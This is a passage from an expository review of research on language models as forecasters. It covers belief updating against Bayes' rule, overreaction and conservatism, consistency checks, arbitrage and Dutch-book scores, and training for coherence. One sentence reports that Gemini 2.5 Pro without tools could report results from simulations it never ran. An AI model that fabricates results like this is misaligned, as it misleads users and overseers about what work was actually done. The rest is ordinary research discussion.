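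Forecasting setups with slopes further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores. With chain of thought, a slope of zero went with a score slightly better than 0.25, which is the score from always saying 50%, while a slope of 0.04 went with a score worse than 0.25. He and colleagues did not find this link for paper acceptances, perhaps because conference decisions are noisy. They describe the link in forecasting as causal, but they never changed the slope while holding everything else fixed, so the link could arise because weaker models both entrench more and forecast worse.

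In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke and colleagues found the opposite pattern in newer models. They gave models ten rounds to find the best combination of components, such as the solvent and catalyst for a reaction or the amino acids in a protein. In each round, a model chose a batch of experiments and then saw the results. A judge model read its reasoning and estimated how probable the model thought it was that each component belonged to the best combination. The researchers also inferred the model's beliefs from the experiments it chose, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.76.

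After the correction for noise, all five models overreacted on all six datasets where the researchers measured beliefs. The models' beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as they did later. The overreaction persisted when the researchers replaced the chemical names with unrelated words such as car brands and trees, so it is unlikely that the models overreacted only because they began with overconfident ideas about chemistry that the data rightly overturned.

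| | He and colleagues | Akke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5, GLM-4.7 |
| Task | Forecasts, disputed opinions, paper acceptances | Choosing experiments |
| New material between readings | The model's own reasoning | Experimental results |
| Measure of belief | A judge model's estimate from the reasoning | The same, checked against the model's choices |
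| Noise correction | No | Yes |
| Typical result | Small positive slopes | Negative slopes |

These results do not conflict. Noise cannot explain the difference, because correcting He and colleagues' slopes for it would only make them more positive. The most plausible explanation is that the new material came from different sources. Gemma 3 12B showed both tendencies in a single experiment, becoming more confident when it saw only its own answer and overreacting when it received contrary advice. But the two studies also used different models and tasks, and neither ran the other's task on its own models, so this explanation is untested.

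In both studies, wrong starting probabilities could also have skewed the slopes, even if every update was correct. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, address this by comparing updates that start from similar probabilities. They tested models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, the newest in any of these experiments.

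Each model received a biological hypothesis, for example, that a drug reduces a gene's activity in a certain type of cancer cell. It then saw up to sixteen related experimental results, one at a time, and gave a new probability after each. A separate experiment, which the model never saw, determined whether the hypothesis was supported. Half of the hypotheses were supported.

A model that raises its probability for a hypothesis from 30% to 60% multiplies the odds by 3.5. If such moves are the right size, the odds that the hypothesis is supported should be 3.5 times as high as for hypotheses that also started near 30% but barely moved. If the odds are only twice as high, the model has overreacted. Igoe and colleagues found that models did overreact by this standard, and that the order of the results affected their probabilities.

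Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol gave the supported one the higher probability about three times in four. But their probabilities were generally too low, and their Brier scores were no better than if they had always said 50%. Telling models that half of the hypotheses were true made them better calibrated but worse at ranking the hypotheses. The researchers also trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to improve its Brier score, and one version of it came closest to updating by the right amount.

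### News and human forecasters

Small open models have shown the opposite problem when reading the news. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) introduced EvolveCast, a test made up of 1,613 pairs, each matching a news item with one of 203 Metaculus forecasting questions. A model forecast each question as of its opening date and again as of the date of the news. Yuan and colleagues compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the combined forecast of at least 100 people on Metaculus.

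Yuan and colleagues tested three small versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the Qwen and Llama models they were based on. The models' stated probabilities moved in the same direction as the crowd's, or stayed still when the crowd's did, in only 22% to 35% of cases. Random guessing among up, down and still would score about 33%. Every model's forecasts were further from the crowd's after it was given the news than before. When asked directly whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it alone, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model matched the crowd in almost half of the cases, up from about a third. It was therefore better at identifying the direction of a change than at producing two probabilities that showed it.

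Yuan and colleagues describe the updates as conservative, but some of that may be justified. The crowd's change reflects everything that had happened since the question opened, while the model usually saw one article's title and headline. A forecaster with less evidence should often move less. However, giving the models all the news items in order did not consistently help, so missing news does not fully explain the conservative updates.

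The measurements are also rough. The models stated probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, which cannot record a move from 52% to 55%. The researchers converted the crowd's probabilities to a scale that stops at 73%, so a model that agreed with the crowd at 95% would appear more than 20 points off. Even a crowd with a good forecasting record may not respond to a particular headline as Bayes' rule requires.

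### Comparing updates with Bayes' theorem

In some experiments, researchers calculate the probability the model should have reached. To update correctly, a model multiplies the odds of one claim against a rival by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the first claim is true divided by its probability if the rival is true.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, took all of these quantities from the model itself. In one example, a speaker says they like "social observers", and the model predicts whether their favourite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. In separate runs, the researchers measured the model's probability for each author before the remark, its probability for the remark given each author, and its probability for each author after the remark.

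Across 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between the actual and the required updates ranged from 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters. Larger models generally scored higher. But every model updated too little, and in the ten models with detailed results the updates were 30% to 48% of the required size. Part of this shortfall may come from the method, because random errors in the measured likelihood ratios would flatten the slope of actual against required updates. None of these models had more than about 15 billion parameters, and none had been trained to follow instructions or to reason at length.

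*BayesBench*, by Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), gives models evidence gradually over a conversation. It tests seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model is given the results of 100 tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and predicts the next one. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), or 70% after six heads in eight tosses. Small models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, while those of larger models often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

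The overshooting may partly reflect how the researchers measured it. They asked the model to predict the next toss, then recorded the probability it placed on the answer "heads". If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best single prediction is always heads, so a model could place nearly all its probability on that answer even if it had estimated the coin's bias correctly.

In another task, the models saw a person's film ratings, worked out which of four types of viewer the person was, and predicted a rating for a new film. On a scale from 0 to 100, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's answer about the viewer's type was 45 away from the Bayesian answer, compared with 61 for the 3-billion one. But the larger model's predicted ratings were further from the Bayesian answer, at 53 compared with 28. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the Bayesian calculation used the full distribution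 of ratings for each type and the models saw only averages. Still, it shows that a model can improve its beliefs about a hidden cause without improving the predictions that depend on it.

Samanta and colleagues also found that taking part in a conversation can change how models use evidence. They gave models disputes from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the person posting was in the wrong. Models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when a simulated poster told them the story in conversation than when they read the same facts in neutral segments. This bias shrank in the larger models as they received more facts.

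*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates became less Bayesian as strategic games went on. In the early rounds, beliefs measured inside the network followed Bayes' theorem much more closely than the beliefs the models stated.

Newer models do far better when they can reason at length and the problem supplies all the numbers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented protein classes, told the models how likely each experimental result was for each class, and asked for updated probabilities as results came in. Without extended reasoning, five open models, from Qwen 2.5 to Gemma 4, gave probabilities far from the Bayesian answer after a few experiments. Two Gemma 4 models and one Qwen 3.6 model supported extended reasoning, and their answers were almost exactly right when they used it.

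A harder version required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this requirement, but without tools it could report results from simulations it had never run. With code execution, it wrote a suitable simulation and came close to the Bayesian answer. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) likewise found nearly exact arithmetic in nine of the ten configurations it tested, in a task where models were given the contents of the urns and drew conclusions from coloured chips.

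The main difficulty for current reasoning models is probably judging how much the evidence matters, rather than the arithmetic of updating. Filbry and colleagues gave the models the likelihoods, while Igoe and colleagues left them to judge how much a result for one drug should change their probabilities for another. A forecaster reading about a committee vote has to make the same kind of judgment. A model could therefore pass a test with urns and still change its probabilities too much in response to real news.

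Filbry and colleagues also compared related forecasts made in separate chats with those made in a single conversation. They used 30 sets of questions, each testing a basic rule of probability. For example, a film should be at least as likely to be rated 90% or more as 95% or more. For almost every combination of model and rule, forecasts from separate chats broke the rule in more than half of the sets. In a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

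Filbry and colleagues recommend that AI systems used for science keep an explicit record of their beliefs between conversations. This would help a model keep its forecasts consistent, but the experiment with hidden answers suggests that the model might also become more confident in an old forecast just because it was its own. An operator could check for this by running the same update three ways: with the record labelled as the model's own, with it labelled as another forecaster's, and without it.

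## Scoring AI forecasters by consistency and making them more consistent

Outcomes are the best test of a forecaster, but they arrive slowly. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, resolved about 500 questions in four years, according to FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, therefore tests its agents on events that have already happened. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes FutureSearch's test set of 1,907 questions about such events, which agents research in a frozen copy of the web so that they cannot look up the answers.

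Good forecasters are hard to rank even with many questions. FutureSearch compared nine agents on 1,430 yes-or-no questions and found a statistically significant difference in only 22 of the 36 pairs. The number of questions needed to detect a difference grows roughly with its inverse square, so a difference half as large takes about four times as many questions. Past events cannot test a current model's ten-year forecasts, because its training data already cover those ten years.

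Anyone can check a system's forecasts for consistency as soon as it makes them, without waiting for the outcomes. If a system gives a bill a 30% chance of becoming law and an 80% chance of failing, at least one of the numbers is wrong, because they add up to more than 100%.

### Ten checks and an arbitrage score

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into an automated test. The researchers take a forecasting question, have a language model write logically related ones, ask the forecaster each question separately, and check whether the answers obey a rule of probability. They use ten such rules.

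| Check | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of the same question get the same probability |
| Consequence | If A implies C, P(A) is at most P(C) |
| And | P(A and C) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(C), and at least P(A) + P(C) − 1 |
| Or | P(A or C) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(C), and at most their sum |
| And-or | P(A) + P(C) = P(A and C) + P(A or C) |
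| But | P(A or C) = P(A) + P(C and not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(C given A) = P(A and C) |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(C given A) × P(D given A and C) = P(A and C and D) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(C) × P(A given C) + P(not C) × P(A given not C) |

The sum in the original bill example is an instance of the expected evidence check.

No forecaster passes such checks exactly, so Paleka and colleagues measure how badly the answers fail. They treat the forecaster as a market maker whose prices move when someone trades. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to q earns ln q − ln p if the claim comes true and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The arbitrage score is the largest total profit that a trader can guarantee across the related questions. If a forecaster gives p to a claim and r to its negation, the score is

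−2 ln( √(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r) )

For the 30% and 80% above, the trader moves the prices to about 24.7% and 75.3% and earns 0.0135 whether or not the bill passes. Paleka and colleagues count any score of 0.01 or more as a violation. Giving 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation scores roughly that much. The logarithms make the score higher for errors near 0% or 100%. For example, answers of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they score about 0.057.

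The forecasters in the test were models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini. They answered 242 questions from prediction sites and 1,000 from news articles. On both sets, o1-mini failed the negation check more than half the time.

Some of the consistency scores tracked accuracy closely. For the conditional check, the correlation between the arbitrage score and the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from prediction sites and 0.71 on questions from the news. No other check exceeded 0.9. The negation check had a correlation of 0.60 on the prediction-site questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters with worse violations were, if anything, more accurate. Part of the pattern arises because better models tend to do better at everything. Error rates on a broad knowledge exam also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 for the prediction-site questions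 and 0.38 for the news questions.

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the "but" check and both conditional checks because, for example, 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. On the news questions, those three checks had the highest correlations between arbitrage score and accuracy, at 0.63, 0.71 and 0.75. Perhaps a check is informative about accuracy only if a forecaster can't pass it by answering 50% every time. The evidence is thin, though, because there were few forecasters and the "but" check's correlation was only 0.20 on the other question set.

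### Supposing an approval and learning of one

Paleka and colleagues do not separately check how forecasters update, reasoning that three of their ten checks already cover conditional probabilities. Those three checks are enough only if a system that learns of an approval gives the same probability it gave when asked to suppose that approval.

In the original example, the system's numbers for the bill pass every consistency check on Monday. On Thursday, after the approval, it gives 100% to the approval and 30% to the bill, and it would also give the bill 30% if asked to suppose an approval. These numbers are consistent with each other too, so the system passes on both days, and neither day's test can show that it has abandoned Monday's 60%.

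The two answers should sometimes differ, because a news report usually contains more than the fact of an approval. But a difference can also be a fault, because a language model may not draw the same conclusion from a hypothetical question as from a news report. Imran and colleagues found that models updated their forecasts less than their own conditional probabilities required.

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) built a forecasting agent that searches the web and states a new probability as it reads. In one experiment, he replaced those stated probabilities with ones computed using Bayes' rule. A model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen, and separately how typical it would be if the event were not. He used the logarithm of the ratio between the two ratings as the update.

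On 80 questions, the best version of this method had a Brier score of about 0.117, compared with 0.088 for the agent's own revised probabilities on the same evidence. The method did worse even though Murphy chose the weight on the evidence that worked best for those same questions. Some of the shortfall may be due to the rating scale, which measures typicality rather than probability. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model's answers under a supposition are better than the ones it gives after reading the evidence.

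A tester could easily check this directly by asking the model about the bill in three ways: after asking it to suppose that the committee approves the bill, after stating only that the committee has approved it, and after providing a full news report. The difference between the first two answers would show the effect of supposing instead of learning, and the difference between the last two would show the effect of everything else in the report. As long as the model's weights stay the same, the tester can run the whole test on Monday, repeating each question several times to average out noise. If the first difference were large, Monday's conditional probabilities would be a poor guide to Thursday's answer, even if they were consistent with one another.

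### Fifteen models and fourteen events

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested a model's whole set of answers for any inconsistency instead of running a list of chosen checks. They showed each model a stock's last sixty daily returns and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. Those ranges combine into 14 events, such as "in one of the two middle ranges", and they asked the model about each event in a separate session. They then computed which bets against the model's answers would guarantee the largest profit per dollar staked.

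In one case, a model gave 40.0% and 38.3% to the two middle ranges, but 81.7% to the return falling in either, about 3.3 points more than their sum. Staking a third of a dollar on each of the three events therefore guarantees a profit of about 1.1 cents. This profit also measures how far the answers are from consistency, since raising the first two by 1.1 points each and lowering the third by 1.1 points would remove the conflict.

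Across 15 models, the average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two measures ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.91. Differences in profit were statistically significant for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 pairs for differences in Brier score.

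These precise scores measure coherence rather than accuracy. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Some of the models may also have been trained on data from the sample period, which could have affected their Brier scores. All the questions concerned stock returns, so the correlation may be weaker for elections or legislation.

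Their further experiments, mostly on GPT-OSS-120B, show how much a consistency score depends on the prompt. When the researchers asked about all 14 events at once, the incoherence almost disappeared, much as it did in Filbry and colleagues' single conversations. It rose by as much as a factor of ten when the user added an irrelevant remark, such as a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. A genuine headline about the company also raised it. This matters for comparisons over time because later prompts usually contain more text than earlier ones, and a model that is coherent when given a bare question may be less so when the prompt includes news.

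GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. A test of stability would rate it as nearly perfect, yet on 48 of the 100 stock-days, someone betting against its answers could have made a guaranteed profit of at least 0.1 cents per dollar. Averaging the five answers helped only a little because they varied so little.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked for forecasts of returns on several future days, and incoherence rose when questions linked the days. Because all of these forecasts were from a single date, they can test whether a model's expectations for Tuesday and Wednesday are consistent with each other, but not whether it revises Wednesday's forecast correctly after seeing Tuesday's returns.

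### Forecasts that are possible but implausible

FutureSearch uses a looser idea of consistency because leading agents rarely fail the simplest logical checks. Suppose an agent gives 8% to Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine and 7% to Russia invading Austria. These numbers obey the laws of probability, but they imply that if Russia invades any such country, there is a 7 in 8 chance that Austria is among its targets. FutureSearch has a reviewing model look for implausible combinations like this and change the forecasts. The average change, in percentage points per question, is the agent's inconsistency score.

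The nine agents' scores ranged from 0.96, for one built on Claude Opus 5, to 2.04, for one built on Claude Sonnet 5. These two agents were also the most and least accurate, respectively, and the rank correlation between score and accuracy across all nine was 0.85. The score separated 26 pairs of agents, four more than the Brier score did.

Spotting the problem with Austria requires knowing something about Russia and Austria, though FutureSearch says it "requires no forecasting talent at all". A reviewer who knows the world well will find more to change in an inaccurate set of forecasts, even if consistency has no value of its own. The score therefore mixes consistency with the reviewer's opinion of the forecasts. It can still be useful for ranking agents, but the 0.85 is weaker evidence about consistency than a similar figure from a purely logical test would be.

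### What consistency on one day shows about the next

Inconsistencies among probabilities stated at the same time complicate any comparison over time. Suppose that on Monday a system gives a 40% chance that a bill will be approved, a 60% chance that it will become law if approved, and a 15% chance that it will be approved and become law. The first and third numbers imply a conditional probability of 15/40, or 37.5%, rather than 60%. If the bill is then approved, the system's new probability cannot match both figures. An operator who finds such a conflict has to resolve it before asking whether Thursday's answer follows from Monday's.

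Passing a consistency test on forecasts made at the same time shows much less about how a model updates. The correlations between coherence and accuracy come from comparing models that were not questioned again later. A well-informed model that overreacts to every piece of news could score well on both in these comparisons. Coherence and accuracy also don't always go together. Reason and colleagues found that TabPFN models were accurate but incoherent.

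The expected evidence check correlates too erratically with the Brier score to justify skipping a real test of updating. It looks like the best candidate for a substitute because it has the same form as the martingale property, with conditional probabilities in place of later ones. But in Paleka and colleagues' two sets of questions, its arbitrage score had correlations of only 0.20 and −0.11 with the Brier score. A second score, which compares each discrepancy with the error expected from random sampling, had correlations of 0.77 and 0.06.

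### Repairing the numbers

Paleka and colleagues also built ArbitrageForecaster, which tries to make a model's forecasts consistent. It takes a question, generates related ones and asks the model about each. It then calculates the consistent probabilities that the imaginary trader would move the prices to, and returns the one for the original question.

ArbitrageForecaster's answers can still conflict. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster combines the first two answers into about 55% for the question, and the last two into about 65% for the first paraphrase. Applying the method repeatedly to its own output narrows such gaps, but Paleka and colleagues estimate that four rounds with all ten checks would cost about $2,500 per question, so they tried only a few checks, using GPT-4o-mini. The table shows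 results on news questions before and after four rounds. Lower numbers are better.

| Check used for repair | Violation of that check | Violation of the conditional check | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.062 → 0.131 | 0.185 → 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.062 → 0.071 | 0.185 → 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.062 → 0.040 | 0.185 → 0.173 |

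The method improved results on each check it targeted, but Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable improvement in accuracy or on the other checks. Repairing negations made the conditional check and the Brier score worse. The expected evidence repair looks more promising because average violations fell on all ten checks, though it may have helped mainly by combining several answers from a noisy model.

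A loss of accuracy is surprising at first, because repairs of this kind are mathematically guaranteed to help. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves a version of this guarantee, that moving inconsistent probabilities to the nearest consistent ones lowers their total squared error whatever the outcome. If a forecaster gives the bill a 30% chance of passing and an 80% chance of failing, the nearest consistent pair is 25% and 75%. The total squared error then falls from 1.13 to 1.125 if the bill passes and from 0.13 to 0.125 if it fails.

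But the guarantee covers only the pair's combined error, so one of the two forecasts can still get worse. If the bill passes, the squared error on the forecast that it would pass rises from 0.49 to 0.5625, and only the forecast of failure improves. ArbitrageForecaster has a similar guarantee for the whole set of questions, but it returns only one forecast from each set, which may be one that got worse. If a model handles negated questions badly, combining its answers to them with its direct forecasts can make the direct forecasts worse on average.

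The method ties a forecast to the other answers the model gives at the same time, including conditional probabilities when the expected evidence check is used. It never uses Monday's forecast when producing Thursday's, so it would not prevent an unexplained change from one to the other.

FutureSearch's reviewer can instead decide which number is at fault. In the example about Russia, it would raise the 8% slightly and lower the 7% a lot. After such changes, the Brier scores of all nine agents improved, by 0.0003 to 0.0031, but only four of the gains were statistically significant. The forecasts that the reviewer changed improved by 0.0048 on average. The less consistent agents generally gained more.

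The reviewer worked through the forecasts in date order and used only questions that the agent could already have seen, which prevents later information from leaking into earlier forecasts. FutureSearch did not compare an agent's earlier and later answers to the same question, so this does not test revision. The gains may also have come from the second opinion that the reviewer gave each forecast, rather than from consistency. FutureSearch could separate the two effects by having the same reviewer revise each forecast without seeing the related ones.

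FutureSearch's commercial product does compare a customer's new forecasts with earlier ones, which it stores. Before it did, repeating a question an hour later quite often produced a different number, according to the company's *The shared world model behind every forecast*. If someone asked last week when a company would go public and asks today about its revenue, both answers should rest on the same assumptions about its business. FutureSearch's *World Modeling* adds that later runs of a question "are pulled toward earlier ones" unless the customer turns the feature off.

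This makes the system's new forecasts depend partly on shared reasons and partly on its old numbers. Staying close to the old numbers helps when two runs differ because of noise, for the same reason that averaging them would, but it does harm when the first run contained a mistake. Anyone checking whether the forecaster would reach the same answer again has to turn the feature off, as FutureSearch advises for repeated runs.

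### Carrying a written record

Murphy's agent, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, keeps a record that Murphy calls a belief state. It contains a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence for and against, and a list of open questions. At each step, the model reads the record and the latest search results, rewrites the record, and chooses what to look up next. It submits a forecast after at most ten steps. Although the agent is called Bayesian, it doesn't use a formula to calculate each probability from the previous one.

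Murphy tested the record by running the same agent with and without it on 400 forecasting questions. He measured accuracy with the Brier Index, which rescales the Brier score so that always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The record raised the index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 scored 0.4 lower with it, a difference that chance could explain. With the record, separate runs of each Gemini model on the same market question also agreed much more closely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the typical spread between runs fell from 9 points to 3.

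Murphy also tested an agent that saw only its latest record and search result. On 92 questions, it did slightly better than the agent that saw the full history, but again the difference could be due to chance. A short record may therefore preserve most of what a forecaster needs from its past, at least over ten steps.

One run shows why a record of an agent's earlier probabilities should not bind its final forecast. The agent was asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. It started at 50%, fell to 5% after its first search, and rose to 65% when it learned of the executive order on the name. It stayed there for several steps while its searches turned up little, and then submitted 28%. It made this last change without a new search result, by combining two things it already knew, that the site used static map images and that someone would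 have to edit them by hand. The site did not make the change in time, so the late revision improved the forecast, and a rule against moving without new evidence would have blocked it.

The record binds the agent mainly to its reasons, but it also includes the old probability. Since Gemma 3 12B became more confident merely from being shown its own earlier answer, an operator might do better to keep the evidence and hide the probability. Murphy did not test that version. His agent also revises its forecasts within a single session, while searching material that already exists, so it is unclear whether a record would work as well over several weeks of real news.

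### Reducing drift

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply the martingale property to a model's own answers. They have a model answer one multiple-choice question many times, with all its previous answers in view. The model gets no new information from outside, so its expected probability for each option should stay constant. When they tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on a question from a common-sense test, the average probabilities shifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled.

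Kim and colleagues propose two ways to reduce the early drift. One is to ask the model the question several times in separate sessions and put those answers into the prompt before the sequence begins. The other is to train the model further with a penalty for drift. Both methods substantially reduced drift on multiple-choice tests without lowering accuracy.

A stable sequence is not necessarily a sign of good judgment. Consider a model that simply copies the frequencies of its earlier answers. After three As and one B, it gives A 75%. If the next answer is A, the share of As becomes 4/5, and if it is B, the share becomes 3/5. The expected next probability is

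0.75 × 4/5 + 0.25 × 3/5 = 0.75

This model satisfies the martingale property exactly, even though it no longer reasons about the question. Kim and colleagues tentatively suggest that earlier answers give the model a cue about how uncertain it is. This explanation is more favorable to the model, but it also involves feedback from the model's own output.

This method ties a model to its past answers more directly than the others here, which is reasonable when nothing has happened between answers. A test for forecasters should also insert real evidence partway through the sequence and check that the trained model still responds to it.

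### Training against a bookmaker

Another approach is to build consistency into the model by penalizing incoherent answers. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using as the penalty the largest profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's answers, which is the same quantity that Andrews and Sarkar measure. It is zero exactly when the answers are coherent, and a computer can calculate it without knowing any outcomes. Andrews would apply the penalty only to answers given in a single role, since it is not clear that a model playing two different characters should give both the same opinions.

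Training may make a model more coherent without a separate penalty for incoherence. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions also reduced its arbitrage violations, although the training did not target them.

Dragonevskiy trained small models this way. The model assigns probabilities, a simulated trader looks for bets that are certain to win, and the training penalizes the model for the trader's profit. This cut the profit available from negated claims about a hundredfold, but half of the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. The penalty allows this because a model that assigns 50% to every claim and its negation leaves the trader nothing to exploit. Adding a penalty for poor calibration prevented the collapse without reducing accuracy. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the answers after training were almost perfectly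 consistent, but most of them were also close to 0% or 100%, so some of the consistency came from extreme confidence.

Dragonevskiy also gives a reason to expect ordinary training to make a model inconsistent between sessions. In the example, half of the training text comes from writers who say a bill will pass and half from writers who say it won't. The first group writes formally 80% of the time and the second only 20% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the bill an 80% chance of passing when the prompt is formal and a 20% chance when it is casual. These are correct predictions of what the writer would say, but a user's tone has no bearing on whether the bill will pass. A trader could buy a $1 contract on the bill from the model at 20 cents in a casual session and sell it back at 80 cents in a formal one. More data of the same kind would not remove the difference.

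Penalizing such differences would help a user who asks formally on Monday and casually on Thursday, with no news in between. The trainer must choose the pairs of prompts carefully, because penalizing all differences between Monday and Thursday would teach the model to ignore events. For prompts that contain news, the trader could instead use the diachronic Dutch book. Training would then penalize the gap between the answer to "Suppose the committee approves" and the answer after a report that it has approved. Neither Andrews nor Dragonevskiy tests this. Such a penalty would tie later answers to conditional probabilities, but the model could close the gap by changing either number, so the trainer would still need outcomes to keep the model from making the more accurate number worse.

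Arun's *Recursive forecasting* proposes training a model's earlier forecasts to match its later ones, rather than the reverse. The method is meant for models that optimize only for rewards they will receive soon, and so have little incentive to forecast distant events well. In August, the model predicts the forecast it will give in September for an election in November. In September it predicts its October forecast, and in October it predicts the result. The trainer rewards the model for matching each forecast to the next one, and the last forecast to the result.

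Under a scoring rule like the squared error, the best August answer is the average of the forecasts the model expects to give later, so the reward pushes it towards Reflection. The September forecast can still follow the evidence. The final comparison with the outcome is essential, because otherwise the model could get a perfect score by repeating any number it liked. A version of the Ulysses problem also arises if the model expects its September forecast to be too optimistic, since the reward then encourages it to copy that optimism in August. Arun expects training to correct such biases as the errors show up at each step, but this depends on the later forecasts also being scored against the outcome.
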